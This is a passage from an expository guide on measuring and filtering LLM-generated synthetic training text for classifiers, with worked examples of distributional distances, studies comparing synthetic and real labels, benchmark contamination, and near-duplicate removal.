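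The firm should also run the test within each class. Otherwise a message's topic hints at whether it is synthetic, because takeovers are far more common in the synthetic pool than among real messages. Testing within each class can also detect wrong labels, since a refund dispute labeled as billing may look entirely real but will stand out among real billing messages.

### Distances between embeddings

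An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The firm can treat each list as a point and measure how far the synthetic points lie from the real ones. Generated texts tend to lie close together, as the Reddit posts Yu and colleagues generated did. *Human Texts Are Outliers* (2025) reports that generated texts also lie relatively far from human ones.

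Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares average similarities:

MMD²(P, Q) = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

Here x and x′ are random real texts, y and y′ are random synthetic ones, and the kernel k scores how similar two texts are. If P and Q match, a real text and a synthetic one are as similar on average as two real texts or two synthetic ones, and the result is zero.

To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that each embedding is a single number. The two real messages are at −1 and +1, and both synthetic messages are at 0. With the linear kernel k(x, y) = xy, MMD² is the squared difference between the two means. Both means are 0, so the distance is zero, although the synthetic messages have no variety at all. The Gaussian kernel k(x, y) = exp(−(x − y)²/2) does detect the difference. The average similarity is (1 + 1 + 2e⁻²)/4 ≈ 0.568 for the real pairs, 1 for the synthetic pairs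 and e^(−1/2) ≈ 0.607 for the mixed pairs, so

MMD² ≈ 0.568 + 1 − 2 × 0.607 ≈ 0.35

The Gaussian kernel has a width, here set to 1. If the width is far larger than the distances between texts, the kernel behaves almost like the linear one, and if it is far smaller, every pair of different texts counts as dissimilar. *A General Method for Detecting Information Generated by Large Language Models* (2025) therefore uses a combination of Gaussian kernels. Ren and colleagues use MMD to set the weight of each synthetic text.

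The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance over which one has to move the synthetic points to turn them into the real ones:

W₁ = min Σ γᵢⱼ d(yᵢ, xⱼ)

Here d is the distance between two points, and γᵢⱼ is the share of probability moved from synthetic point yᵢ to real point xⱼ. The minimum is over all ways of moving probability that reproduce the real distribution exactly. *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text* (Wang, Manole and colleagues, 2026) divides this distance into two parts. The first is the average distance from each synthetic text to its nearest real text, which reflects poor fidelity. The second is the extra distance needed to cover all of the real data, which reflects poor diversity. The paper divides each part by the average distance between real texts and converts the result, r, to a score exp(−r), where 1 is best.

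The table applies these measures to the two real points at −1 and +1.

| Synthetic points | MMD², linear | MMD², Gaussian | Wasserstein | Fidelity | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both at 0 | 0 | 0.35 | 1 | 0.37 | 1 |
| Both at +1 | 1 | 0.43 | 1 | 1 | 0.37 |
| Both at 10 | 100 | 1.57 | 10 | 0.0001 | 0.37 |

Synthetic points at 0 and at +1 have the same Wasserstein distance from the real data, even though those at 0 lie between the two real kinds and match neither, while those at +1 match one kind and leave out the other. Moving the synthetic points from 10 to 100 would multiply the Wasserstein distance by ten but leave the Gaussian MMD² at 1.57.

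The Fréchet distance, a standard measure for generated images, simplifies the comparison by fitting a normal distribution to each set of embeddings and taking the Wasserstein distance between the two. It therefore uses only means and covariances. *MAUVE* (2021) compared it on text with a new measure, also called MAUVE, which has a maximum score of 1. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) warns that MAUVE depends on the sample size and the embedding model, and that two samples from the same distribution may score below 1. A score of 0.8 is therefore hard to interpret on its own.

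### Precision and coverage

Precision is the share of synthetic texts that lie close to some real text, and recall is the share of real texts that lie close to some synthetic text. *Exploring Precision and Recall to assess the quality and diversity of LLMs* (2024) adapted these measures from images to text. A pool of polished messages about one late fee could have precision near 100% and recall near zero.

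A text usually counts as "close" to another if it is no farther away than that other text's k-th nearest neighbour of the same kind, real or synthetic. *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* (Naeem, Oh and colleagues, 2020) showed that the versions then in use could fail to detect that two distributions were identical, and that outliers distorted their scores. The paper proposed density and coverage, which use neighbourhoods around the real examples only. Density reflects how many of these neighbourhoods each synthetic example falls into. Coverage is the share of real examples with at least one synthetic example in their neighbourhood.

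Recall and coverage are meant to measure much the same thing, but on tiny samples they can disagree completely. If the real points are again at −1 and +1, both synthetic points are at 0, and k = 1, coverage is 100% and recall is 0%. The real points are 2 apart, so each has a neighbourhood of radius 2, which includes the synthetic points. The synthetic points coincide, so their neighbourhoods have zero radius and include neither real point.

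Larger samples don't remove every problem. Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, ran 12 fidelity and diversity measures through simple artificial tests with known answers, and every measure failed many of them. None could reliably show whether a dataset was good in absolute terms, rather than just better than another. All were sensitive to the number of examples, and many still were near 10,000 examples. None passed a test in which two datasets differed greatly in one dimension but matched in many others. A text embedding has hundreds of dimensions, so a synthetic pool could differ from real messages in one feature that matters for the label and still score well.

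### Six examples and the noise floor

These problems are worst for a class with six real examples. The MMD calculation above included each point's similarity to itself, which is always 1. A common alternative leaves out these self-similarities to avoid bias, and for the same four points it gives −0.08 instead of 0.35. An unbiased estimate from a small sample can be negative even though the true squared distance never is.

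Keeping the self-pairs inflates the estimate instead. Suppose the generator is perfect and two random takeover messages have an average similarity of 0.5. With 1,000 synthetic messages and six real ones, MMD² would still average about 0.084. With 180 real messages, it would average 0.003. A firm that compared the two numbers might conclude that its synthetic takeover messages were much worse than its synthetic billing messages, even though both were perfect.

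The firm also can't tell whether the pool covers a kind of message that is missing from its real examples. A kind that makes up 10% of takeovers has a 53% chance of being missing from six real examples chosen at random.

To learn how much distance arises by chance, the firm can compare its real messages with each other. It splits its 180 real billing messages at random into two sets of 90, measures the distance between the sets, and repeats this a few hundred times. These distances form the noise floor, the range to expect when both sets come from customers. The firm then compares random sets of real and synthetic billing messages in the same way, again using 90 of each because the distances depend on sample size. If the distances between real and synthetic messages are mostly well above the noise floor, the firm has found a gap. Wang and colleagues used a similar baseline when they tested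 their scores on texts sorted by topic, scoring one half of the real texts against the other.

The noise floor is of little use for takeovers, because there are only ten ways to split six messages into two groups of three. A permutation test uses the data better. The firm mixes the six real messages with six synthetic ones, reassigns the labels "real" and "synthetic" at random many times, and checks how often the distance is at least as large as the original. There are 924 possible assignments, so the test can still detect a very large gap. But if it doesn't detect one, six messages are too few to conclude that the pool is a good match.

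For the overall comparison, the firm can weight the pool to match the real class shares, then compare it with thousands of unlabelled messages. The result will be precise, but billing and delivery account for 90% of it.

### Which measures predict accuracy on real data

A distance is useful for choosing between synthetic pools only if pools with a smaller distance train better classifiers. Much of the evidence comes from images. In experiments presented at the computer-vision conference WACV in 2024, recall was a better indicator of classifier accuracy than precision, density or coverage. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, images from the generator StyleGAN-XL had higher precision than images from the generator LSGM (0.75 against 0.66) but much lower recall (0.34 against 0.65). Classifiers trained on the StyleGAN-XL images labelled 78.9% of real test images correctly, compared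 with 85.6% for LSGM and 91.8% for real training data. The experiments covered only a few datasets.

More realistic images can be worse training data. In *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026) tested 13 open image generators released between 2022 and 2025. They had each generator make 500 images for each of 200 classes, from prompts that contained only the class name. They then trained a ResNet-50 classifier on each generator's images and tested it on real photographs and on further images from the same generator.

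| Training images | Released | Accuracy on real photographs | Accuracy on images from the same generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | – | 73.0% | – |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2022 | 45.5% | 79.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.0 | 2024 | 39.4% | 92.6% |
| Flux-dev | 2024 | 19.3% | 95.5% |
| Qwen-Image | 2025 | 9.9% | 97.9% |

Newer generators followed prompts better, but classifiers trained on their images generally performed worse. The high scores in the last column rule out faulty training. Several of the poor sets had high density and low coverage, so their images clustered in a small part of the real range. Adamkiewicz and colleagues also ran the test in reverse and found that classifiers trained on real photographs labelled the synthetic images well. A firm that checks its pool with a classifier trained on real messages could therefore be misled, because a pool of easy, typical messages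 would pass.

Prompting with detailed captions of real photographs raised both coverage and accuracy but did little for fine texture. That weakness has no obvious counterpart in text, so the trend may not carry over, and the little evidence from text doesn't show it. Inoshita ran one augmentation method with Llama-3.1-8B and with the newer Qwen3-8B. On the most imbalanced dataset, which has 28 emotions, macro F1 was higher with Qwen3-8B (0.281 against 0.229). On the balanced datasets, the results hardly differed.

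Two other image studies suggest that general-purpose distances are weak guides to how useful synthetic data will be for training. *Discriminative Span as a Predictor of Synthetic Data Utility via Classifier Reconstruction* (2026) compared several measures with the best F1 score that a classifier reached after training on each synthetic set. With one embedding model, the correlation was 0.52 for the Fréchet distance and −0.29 for embedding similarity, but 0.99 for the accuracy of a simple linear classifier on the embeddings. *Let Training Guide Selection* (Wu, Lakdawala and colleagues, 2026) added synthetic images to real ones and removed about a quarter of them by different rules. Compared with keeping everything, two rules that favoured closeness to the real embeddings changed accuracy by −0.39 to +0.45 percentage points, and random removal by −0.12 to +0.29 points.

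In one controlled experiment on text, a diversity score closely tracked the accuracy of a model trained on synthetic data. Wang and colleagues made seven datasets by having GPT-4.1 rewrite school maths problems, starting from between 0.1% and 10% of the original set. Starting from fewer problems gave less variety. They fine-tuned a small language model on each dataset, and its accuracy had a correlation of 0.97 with their diversity score and no significant correlation with their fidelity score. However, they had varied diversity while keeping fidelity similar, so the result doesn't show that fidelity is unimportant. They also used a synthetic reference set, because differences in style between real and generated problems would have obscured the differences they wanted to measure.

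More variety doesn't always help. *What Matters in LLM-generated Data* (2025) describes generated stories that covered the range of the real ones and extended well beyond it. Models trained on generated data did worse than models trained on real data, whether the generated data were less or more diverse.

Simple text statistics are no more dependable. Across Inoshita's 11 methods, macro F1 had an average correlation of −0.17 with the share of unique texts and −0.34 with text length. Its average correlation with the type-token ratio, the number of different words divided by the total number of words, was stronger at +0.51. But this ratio tends to fall as texts get longer, so the correlations with text length and type-token ratio may partly reflect the same effect.

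*RoSE* (Cegin, Pecher and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct test for text classification. The study used six language models to generate data for three tasks in 11 languages, giving 33 cases, and checked how often each measure identified the generator whose data trained the classifier that did best on human-labelled texts. Choosing by average distance between embeddings found the best generator in 7 cases and choosing by type-token ratio in 3, compared with 5 for random choice and 12 for always choosing the largest model. The study left out MAUVE because it did no better than chance in early tests with only ten human examples per label.

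The paper's own measure, RoSE, scores a generator by training a small classifier on its texts, testing that classifier on the texts of every other generator, and averaging the results. It succeeded in 20 of the 33 cases. Classifiers trained on texts from the generators RoSE picked were on average 0.76 percentage points worse than those trained on texts from the best generator, compared with 2.52 points when choosing the largest model. RoSE's scores had a correlation of about 0.6 with accuracy on human-labelled texts.

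RoSE needs human examples in the prompts but no human test set. When the prompts had no human examples, three simpler measures picked better generators than RoSE did. RoSE can also miss a labelling error that all the generators share, because a classifier trained on one generator's messages will still do well on messages from the others.

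## What the gap costs when labelled data are scarce

In the broadest multilingual comparison described here, classifiers trained on synthetic texts scored about 6 to 10 points lower on average than classifiers trained on the same number of real texts. Individual losses ranged from nothing to more than 40 points. Whether synthetic data are worth using therefore depends on the task, the language, the number of real labels and what else the money could buy.

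### Equal amounts of real and synthetic data

*A Rigorous Evaluation of LLM Data Generation Strategies for Low-Resource Languages* (Anikina, Cegin and colleagues, 2025) covers 11 languages and three classification tasks: ten intents (kinds of request to a voice assistant), seven topics, and positive or negative sentiment. Four open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters each wrote 100 texts per label. The researchers tried seven prompting strategies, which combined a description of the label, ten real examples per label (in English or the target language), and a revision step in which the model rejected its own unsuitable texts. They then fine-tuned XLM-R, a multilingual classifier, on either the synthetic texts or 100 real texts per label, with ten runs for each.

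Combining real examples in the target language with revision was the best strategy on two tasks and came within about a point of the best on intents. The table shows this strategy's macro F1, averaged over the four generators.

| Task | Real data | Synthetic data | Smallest loss | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intents | 92.8 | 86.7 | Indonesian, 1.7 | Welsh, 19.4 |
| Topics | 84.0 | 74.1 | Azerbaijani, 6.1 | Swahili, 13.3 |
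| Sentiment | 78.3 | 71.6 | German, none (gain of 1.0) | Swahili, 14.7 |

Adding label descriptions reduced the average loss on intents to 5 points, the figure the paper's abstract highlights. With label descriptions alone, the average loss was 10 points on intents and 14 on each of the other tasks.

Some individual combinations of generator, prompt and language did far worse. For Swahili sentiment, a classifier trained on texts from the 4-billion-parameter Gemma-3 scored 66.3 when the prompt included Swahili examples and the model revised its output. Adding a label description to that prompt lowered the score to 31.7, and also leaving out the revision lowered it to 30.6, 44.5 points below real data. A classifier that gives every text the same label scores about 33 on a balanced two-class test, so the last two classifiers had learned almost nothing useful. Texts from a larger generator, the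 70-billion-parameter Llama-3, also led to a low score on Slovenian sentiment when the prompt used label descriptions alone, 40.2 compared with 83.4 for real data. A test on as few as 60 real messages would usually reveal a failure this large.

Synthetic data sometimes outperform real data. For German sentiment, training on one generator's texts gave a score of 73.1, against 65.8 for real data. *Multi-Sample Prompting and Actor-Critic Prompt Optimization for Diverse Synthetic Data Generation* tested synthetic data for classifying software requirements. The best synthetic sets scored 9.5 points lower than real data on functional requirements, but 7.8 points higher on security and 15.4 higher on defects, where real data had reached an F1 score of only 37%. Synthetic data seem most likely to outperform real data when the available real data are too few or too noisily labelled to train a good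 classifier. Subjective tasks tend to show the largest drop in performance with synthetic data, partly because the generator and the annotators disagree about the labels.

### How the balance shifts as real labels accumulate

Anikina and colleagues plotted how a classifier's score changed with the number of training examples in Azerbaijani and Welsh. Scores levelled off at around 50 to 60 texts per label when the classifier was trained on synthetic data, but generally kept rising when it was trained on real data.

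Pecher and colleagues found the same pattern in *Better as Generators Than Classifiers*. They used the same 11 languages and three tasks, and added sarcasm detection in English. The generator, LLaMA-3 70B, also checked its own texts. The researchers fine-tuned a larger version of XLM-R on random subsets of either these texts or human-labelled ones, with 20 runs per setting. With up to about 100 training texts in total, classifiers trained on either source did about equally well. With 400, those trained on human-labelled texts scored up to 10 points higher in the low- and medium-resource languages and up to 5 points higher in English and German. Synthetic data also caused more failed runs, in which the classifier did worse than chance, and made the results more sensitive to training settings.

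A simple model explains the shape of these curves. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the error is 5% + 60%/√n with n real examples, and 8 points higher with n synthetic examples because of the distribution gap. Then 400 synthetic examples give an error of 16%, which beats 25 real ones at 17%. But the error stays above 13% however many synthetic examples are added, while 57 real examples bring it below that. Synthetic data help at first because they are plentiful, but adding more reduces only the sampling error and leaves the 8-point gap, so real data eventually overtake them.

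In practice, a firm with some real labelled texts would add synthetic ones to them. Yousefiramandi and Cooney (2026), in *When Does Synthetic Patent Data Help?*, did this for patents with 64 possible labels, using four amounts of real data. They report micro F1, which pools all labelling decisions, so common labels count most. Each figure for added synthetic data comes from the best of several generators and methods.

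| Real patents | Real data only | With synthetic data | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 165 | 0.120 | 0.702 | 0.582 |
| 781 | 0.239 | 0.763 | 0.524 |
| 1,409 | 0.637 | 0.793 | 0.156 |
| 9,566 | 0.876 | 0.883 | 0.007 |

Most of the first gain disappears when the classifier trains longer on the real data. When Yousefiramandi and Cooney repeated the 165 real patents until the training set was as large as the augmented one, the score rose to 0.678, leaving a gain of only 0.024 for the synthetic texts. The original run had allowed at most ten passes over the 165 patents, or about 110 updates to the classifier, which was probably too few. The result also depends on the classifier. With ModernBERT, a newer model, repetition reached only 0.354, while synthetic data reached 0.622. At 781 patents, swapping and deleting words in the real texts brought the first classifier to 0.750, almost level with the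 0.756 from newly generated texts. Longer training on the real data and these simple edits are therefore worth trying before a firm credits an improvement to the generator.

Even with all 9,566 patents, adding synthetic texts raised macro F1 from 0.646 to 0.702, because rare labels gained more than common ones. The number of real examples per class is therefore a better guide than the total to how much synthetic texts will help. The firm with 300 labelled messages has 180 about billing, where synthetic texts may add little, but only six about takeovers, where they may help more.

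### How many synthetic examples one real label is worth

One way to measure the gap is to compare learning curves and find how many synthetic examples give the same score as a given number of real ones. *Synthetically generated text for supervised text analysis* (2023) gives an example from a related task, finding the names of weapons in tweets. A model needed 500 synthetic tweets, or 300 after tuning of the generation settings, to match 200 real ones. That is 2.5 synthetic tweets for each real one, or 1.5 after tuning. A person had labelled every tweet by hand, including the synthetic ones, so using synthetic tweets saved no labelling work.

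Ashok and May (2024), in *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way*, estimated the rate for generated examples that came with labels. They trained models on synthetic sets of different sizes and fitted a curve to the scores:

y = a₀ + a₁ log x

Here x is the number of synthetic examples and y is the score. They then added 200 human-written examples to a synthetic set, measured the new score y*, and solved for the size of the purely synthetic set that would reach it:

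x* = exp((y* − a₀)/a₁)

Suppose the firm's classifier scores 60% with 1,000 synthetic messages and gains 2 points each time that number doubles (the figures are invented). Adding 200 real messages raises the score to 66%. Gaining those 6 points with synthetic messages alone would take three doublings, so x* is 8,000. The 200 real messages therefore improved the score as much as 7,000 more synthetic ones would have, which is 35 synthetic messages for each real one.

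The estimate is very sensitive to noise: the rate would be 23 if the measured score were 65%, and 52 if it were 67%. The firm should therefore average several training runs and report a range. The estimate also assumes a logarithmic curve, which rises without limit, but scores from synthetic data tend to level off. If the score with real data is above that plateau, no number of synthetic examples will match it, and the formula will give a large but meaningless answer.

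Ashok and May's estimates vary widely. They used GPT-3.5 to generate training data for checking claims against evidence (including WANLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another) and for answering questions about a text. The last column is the median divided by 200.

| Dataset | Synthetic examples needed to match 200 human ones (median) | Middle half of estimates | Per human example |
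|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER (claims) | 237 | −1,400 to 7,073 | 1.2 |
| ROPES (questions) | 6,006 | 3,623 to 21,944 | 30 |
| WANLI (inference) | 16,905 | 9,711 to 22,931 | 85 |
| FairyTaleQA (questions) | 36,901 | 15,129 to 813,135 | 185 |

The figure for FEVER is negative because the score had already levelled off, so extra data of either kind made little difference. For FairyTaleQA, Ashok and May suggest that human examples may raise the score above what synthetic data alone can achieve.

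### Spending the budget on real labels

Human labels are the better purchase when the ratio of their price to that of synthetic examples is below the exchange rate. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) give prices from language-model training, where each example is a pair of responses with the better one marked. They estimate $1.30 for a human-labelled pair and measured about one cent for a synthetic pair in their general helpfulness task, a ratio of 127 to 1. At that ratio, synthetic data would be cheaper for the first three datasets in the table, and human data would be cheaper for FairyTaleQA.

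Their experiments also show why a fixed ratio is not enough. $100 buys 76 human pairs or nearly 10,000 synthetic ones. Most of the improvement from synthetic data came within the first few hundred dollars, after which scores levelled off or fell. Models trained on $1,000 of human data did little better than untrained ones, but at $13,000 two of three scored higher on helpfulness than the best synthetic result. On summarisation, models trained on human data did not match the best synthetic result at any budget tested.

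For a rare class, the price of a real example includes the cost of finding it. If labelling a message costs 50 cents and only one message in 50 is a takeover, a takeover example costs about $25, while a billing example costs less than a dollar. The other 49 labels are somewhat useful too, but synthetic data can still be better value for takeovers and real data for billing.

Another option is to have a language model label real messages instead of writing new ones. The inputs then match the real distribution because they come from customers, and the main remaining risk is wrong labels. *IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026) tested this for a system that matches text to accounting regulations. Training on 4,930 pairs that several language models agreed on gave results similar to training on 1,616 human-labelled pairs. With the model-labelled pairs, recall was somewhat lower for regulations seen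 in training (4.7% against 6.2%) and higher for new ones (40% against 36%). The confidence intervals overlapped, but the test included only 25 new regulations, so they would have overlapped even if the true difference were considerable.

The firm should probably try this first, because it has thousands of unlabelled messages. A set of 10,000 should contain about 200 takeovers. A language model could pick out a few hundred likely ones for staff to check. It would miss takeovers it does not recognise, so the firm should also label some random messages.

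### Using the language model as the classifier

The firm could also skip training and ask a large model to label each incoming message. Pecher and colleagues compared this with training smaller models on texts the large model generated. Smaller models trained on all the synthetic texts beat the large model by about 10 points on average. Fine-tuned XLM-R gained 13 points in low-resource languages and 5 to 6 in English and German.

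Results varied widely around this average, depending on the task. In intent classification, smaller models beat the generator with as few as 10 synthetic texts, and their advantage eventually reached 40 points in low-resource languages. In topic classification, they beat it by up to 5 points in low- and medium-resource languages, but not in English or German. In sentiment classification, they never beat it, and they were 5 points worse in English and German. For English sarcasm, fine-tuning on synthetic texts beat the generator by 12 points of macro F1, but adding more texts did not help, and training on human-labelled data scored up to 4 points higher.

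These comparisons favour the smaller models, because the generator's prompt included ten real examples per label when it wrote texts but none when it classified them. On intents where the smaller models led by 40 points, the generator's accuracy was at most 60%, but it might have been much higher with the same examples in its prompt. The study shows that a smaller model trained on generated texts can beat a large model prompted without examples, but not that large models are inherently poor classifiers.

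In low-resource languages, classifiers trained on synthetic data improve the most over the generator's own classifications, but they often fall furthest short of classifiers trained on real data. Both can happen because the generator classifies and writes poorly in these languages. Synthetic data may be a good start for a Welsh service with no labels. If Welsh speakers are available to label data, their labels are likely to help more than human labels would in English.

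*Comparing Specialised Small and General Large Language Models on Text Classification* (Pecher, Srba and Bielikova, 2024) measured how many real labels a small fine-tuned classifier needs to overtake the best prompted model on average, and the number depends on how many classes there are.

| Dataset | Classes | Prompt without examples | Prompt with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNIPS (intents) | 7 | 30 | 50 |
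| DBPedia (topics) | 14 | 40 | 50 |
| AG News (topics) | 4 | 40 | 300 |
| SST2 (sentiment) | 2 | 350 | 9,000 |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 2 | 4,250 | 5,000 |

To outperform the prompted models reliably despite random variation between runs, the classifier needed two to three times as many labels on average. The prompted models included GPT-4o mini and open models of up to 13 billion parameters. Today's models are stronger, so the break-even points have probably risen, but they have not disappeared. *Detecting Churn Intent in Customer Chatbots* (2026) cites a 2026 experiment in which a simple classifier with 189 training examples was more accurate than every language model prompted without examples.

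Running time also matters. In Pecher and colleagues' multilingual study, a full run took 15 GPU hours with the generator and 10 minutes with XLM-R. These times include training but apparently not generating the texts. A firm can also combine the two by sending only the small classifier's uncertain cases to a language model. In the churn paper, a system that did this came within about 2% of the language model's accuracy at half the latency.

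With 300 messages and four classes, the firm is near the point where a trained classifier performs about as well as a language model prompted with examples, so it should test both on its own data. It can use the same cross-validation folds to compare a classifier trained on real messages, one trained on real and synthetic messages, and a language model whose prompt defines the classes and gives examples. If the classifier trained only on real messages works well for billing and delivery, the firm can generate synthetic messages for just the two rarer classes.

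### What the benchmarks may hide

The published tests are easier than many real tasks. Anikina and colleagues kept only ten distinct intents out of 60 to avoid overlapping labels, but the firm's billing messages and refund disputes overlap. They also lowercased all texts and removed punctuation, which hides some of the difference in style between generated and real text.

Researchers may also use more labels than the size of the training set suggests. In the patent study, researchers used another 2,050 labelled patents to tune the decision thresholds, even for the classifier trained on 165 patents. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) cites evidence that results from few training examples look too good when researchers choose models using a large labelled development set.

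Another risk is contamination, which occurs when a language model was trained on the test data. Both multilingual studies took their topic data from SIB-200, which adds topic labels to sentences from FLORES, a public translation benchmark. *Contamination Report for Multilingual Benchmarks* (Ahuja, Gumma and Sitaram, 2024) tested whether models assign a higher probability to the published order of a benchmark's examples than to shuffled orders. A model that was never trained on the benchmark should show no such difference. By this test, all seven models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, had been trained on FLORES.

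*When Flores Bloomz Wrong* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reached a different conclusion about Llama-3.1-8B. It compared Llama with Bloomz, which had been trained on FLORES. Bloomz reproduced many of the reference translations almost word for word, but Llama's translations showed little sign of memorisation. A model can be trained on a benchmark without memorising it, which would reconcile the two results. The order test may also give a false positive here, because FLORES often takes consecutive sentences from the same article, so their original order is more natural than a random one.

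If a generator has memorised test sentences, it may write training texts that resemble them, and synthetic data will look more useful than they would be for private messages. Memorising the labels would also make the model look better as a classifier. Exposure to FLORES alone would not reveal SIB-200's labels. Topic classification had the largest average loss in Anikina and colleagues' results, so any contamination did not close the gap on that task. Neither contamination study tested the generators used in the multilingual experiments.

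Translated test sets can also hide part of the gap. FLORES sentences were originally written in English, and translations tend to be simpler and more literal than text written by native speakers. *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning* (2026) reports that translated test sets tend to be easier than native ones. *Lost in Translation, Found in Other Benchmarks* (2026) points out that when the training data are also translations, the test cannot separate skill in the language from skill with translated text. A generator trained mainly on English may write Welsh that reads like a translation, so its texts could match a translated test set better than they match what Welsh customers write.

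Using the same family of models to write training data and translate test problems can reverse a result. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) did this for Greek maths problems with one commercial family. The original model scored 4.9 points lower on the machine translations than on human ones, while its three fine-tuned versions scored 1.1 to 2.8 points higher. With the machine translations included, fine-tuning appeared to raise scores by 0.6 points, but on the human translations alone the original model led by 1.1 points. A check with 250 human-translated problems found the error, which a search for memorised test items would have missed because the problems were new to the models.

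## Filtering out wrong, repeated and uninformative examples

The firm now has 4,000 candidate messages and wants to remove those that would not help a classifier. It should run the quickest checks first, so that the slower ones have fewer messages to process. Removing broken texts and copies is fairly safe. Label checks are riskier because they also tend to reject correct but unusual messages, which are already scarce in a synthetic pool.

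### Format checks

Simple rules can remove empty texts, refusals, introductions such as "Here are five messages", unfilled placeholders such as "[order number]", and outputs that run several messages together. A language detector can remove texts in the wrong language. Pecher and colleagues screened for this because some of their generated non-English texts contained English.

Filtering by length or spelling can remove good examples. The message "acct hacked pls help" is short and misspelt, but it may be one of the most realistic in the pool.

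Checking messages one at a time also misses shortcuts that only show up across the pool, such as the word "urgent" appearing in most takeover messages and no others. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) tests for these shortcuts by training a classifier on surface features alone and checking that it predicts the labels no better than chance.

### Near-duplicates

A generator that starts a new conversation for each prompt has no record of what it has already written. Lingo and Chhajer (2026), in *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation*, asked GPT-5-mini for 200 batches of five exam questions, clearing the conversation between batches. Of the questions in the last 50 batches, 34% were near-duplicates of questions in the first 50. For ideas about sustainable packaging, the figure was 4%.

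Duplicates make a pool look larger than it is. *TuneAhead* (2026) points out that they also produce nearly identical gradients, so a message with 20 slightly different versions counts about 20 times in training.

The usual measure of overlap is Jaccard similarity. It splits each text into n-grams, which are runs of n words or characters, and divides the number of distinct n-grams that two texts share by the number found in either:

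J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The message "someone has hacked my account and changed my password overnight" and a copy with "accessed" in place of "hacked" share five of their 11 distinct three-word sequences, so J is 5/11, or 0.45. With three-character sequences, they share 51 of 62, so J is 0.82. A threshold is therefore meaningful only for a given kind of n-gram. *SomaliWeb v1* (2026), a collection of Somali web pages, uses 0.80 with three-word sequences, and the data toolkit *CuratorKIT* (2026) defaults to 0.85 with three-character ones. Lago and colleagues used a much stricter 0.4. The firm can choose its own threshold by reading pairs just above and below a few candidate values.

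Comparing every pair takes too long for millions of texts, so large projects use MinHash. It applies a hash function, which turns each n-gram into a number that looks random, and keeps the smallest number for each text. The chance that two texts have the same smallest number equals their Jaccard similarity. Repeating this with 64 hash functions gives each text a signature of 64 numbers, and the share of matching numbers estimates J. To find likely duplicates quickly, the program splits each signature into b bands of r numbers and compares only texts that match on a whole band. For two texts with similarity s, the chance of this is

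1 − (1 − sʳ)ᵇ

With 16 bands of four hash values, as in SomaliWeb, a pair with similarity 0.8 is almost certain to be compared, and a pair with similarity 0.3 has a 12% chance. A pool of 4,000 messages has only about eight million pairs, so the firm can skip MinHash and calculate every similarity exactly.

Removing repeated examples also requires a rule for chains of similar texts. If A resembles B and B resembles C, but A does not resemble C, the firm can remove B and keep both A and C. Lago and colleagues did this by linking similar texts in a graph and choosing a set in which no two texts were linked, and to which no other text could be added without creating a linked pair.

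Word overlap misses paraphrases and translations, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). For example, "My password has stopped working" and "I can't log in any more" share no three-word sequence. Embeddings can catch such pairs. Lingo and Chhajer rejected any text whose embedding had a cosine similarity above 0.85 to that of an earlier text, which flagged "smart water bottle" and "intelligent hydration vessel", for instance.

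Filtering by word overlap can also remove too many examples. Generated texts often share a template but differ in an important detail, which is why *Fine-T2I* (2026), a dataset of image prompts, uses embeddings instead. But embeddings may also miss such details. "My refund has arrived" and "My refund has not arrived" can have very similar embeddings, even though only the second is likely to lead to a dispute. The firm should therefore remove duplicates within each class, and treat near-duplicates with different labels as possible label errors.

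Real customers repeat themselves too, and many write little more than "where is my parcel". Removing duplicates makes such messages rarer in the pool than in real life. The firm can correct this later by giving them more weight.

### Copies of the real examples

The generator may also copy the real messages in its prompt. Lago and colleagues found many near-duplicates of human-written texts in their synthetic data. They first removed duplicates within the synthetic set, then removed these near-duplicates in a separate step. Removing these copies matters most for takeovers, where the prompts keep reusing the same six real messages and copies add nothing new.

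Jaccard similarity is a poor way to find a short message copied into a longer one. If a 60-word synthetic message contains a ten-word real message word for word, it includes all eight of the real message's three-word sequences, but it has 58 in total, so J is only 0.14. The share of the real message's sequences that appear in the synthetic one is a better measure, and here it is 100%.

Detecting paraphrased copies requires embeddings or a language model. *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (2025), a method for generating language-model training data, uses a language model to check whether two texts are almost identical apart from spacing, line breaks and punctuation. This definition of a duplicate deliberately allows texts that cover the same topic in different words. It would suit a firm that wants new versions of its real messages, but it would not filter out examples that retell the same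 six incidents.

### Checking labels against real examples

A classifier trained on the firm's real messages can check the synthetic labels. The firm keeps a candidate if the classifier assigns it the intended label with enough confidence, as Anaby-Tavor and colleagues did. This should catch a delivery complaint labelled as billing, because the classifier was trained on many examples of both.

The classifier filter will work badly for takeovers. A classifier trained on only six takeover messages may assign most new ones to billing or delivery, so the filter would reject good messages and keep those most like the original six. People can check this class instead, which takes less than three hours for 1,000 messages at ten seconds each.

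A simpler check measures how close each candidate is to the real examples of its class. In *Geometric Filtering of LLM-Generated Samples for Few-Shot Text Classification*, Schindler and Ruz (2026) used 10, 25 or 50 real examples per class. They had Gemini 3 Flash write three times as many texts as they needed and kept those whose embeddings were closest to those of the real examples. Adding these texts raised macro F1 by 1.75 points over using the real examples alone, and the distance rule did slightly better than filtering with a teacher model.

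Most of that gain probably came from adding synthetic texts rather than from filtering them. In a further test, Schindler and Ruz added candidates in order of distance, and the closest half gave a macro F1 only 0.52 points higher than the full set. In a related task, finding names in text, unfiltered synthetic data raised the score by 8.40 points and filtering added 0.86, which could be due to chance.

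The distance rule also depends on well-separated classes. With 77 kinds of banking request, the method scored 0.99 points below SMOTE, an older technique that creates new training points by interpolating between the embeddings of real examples.

### Checking labels with other language models

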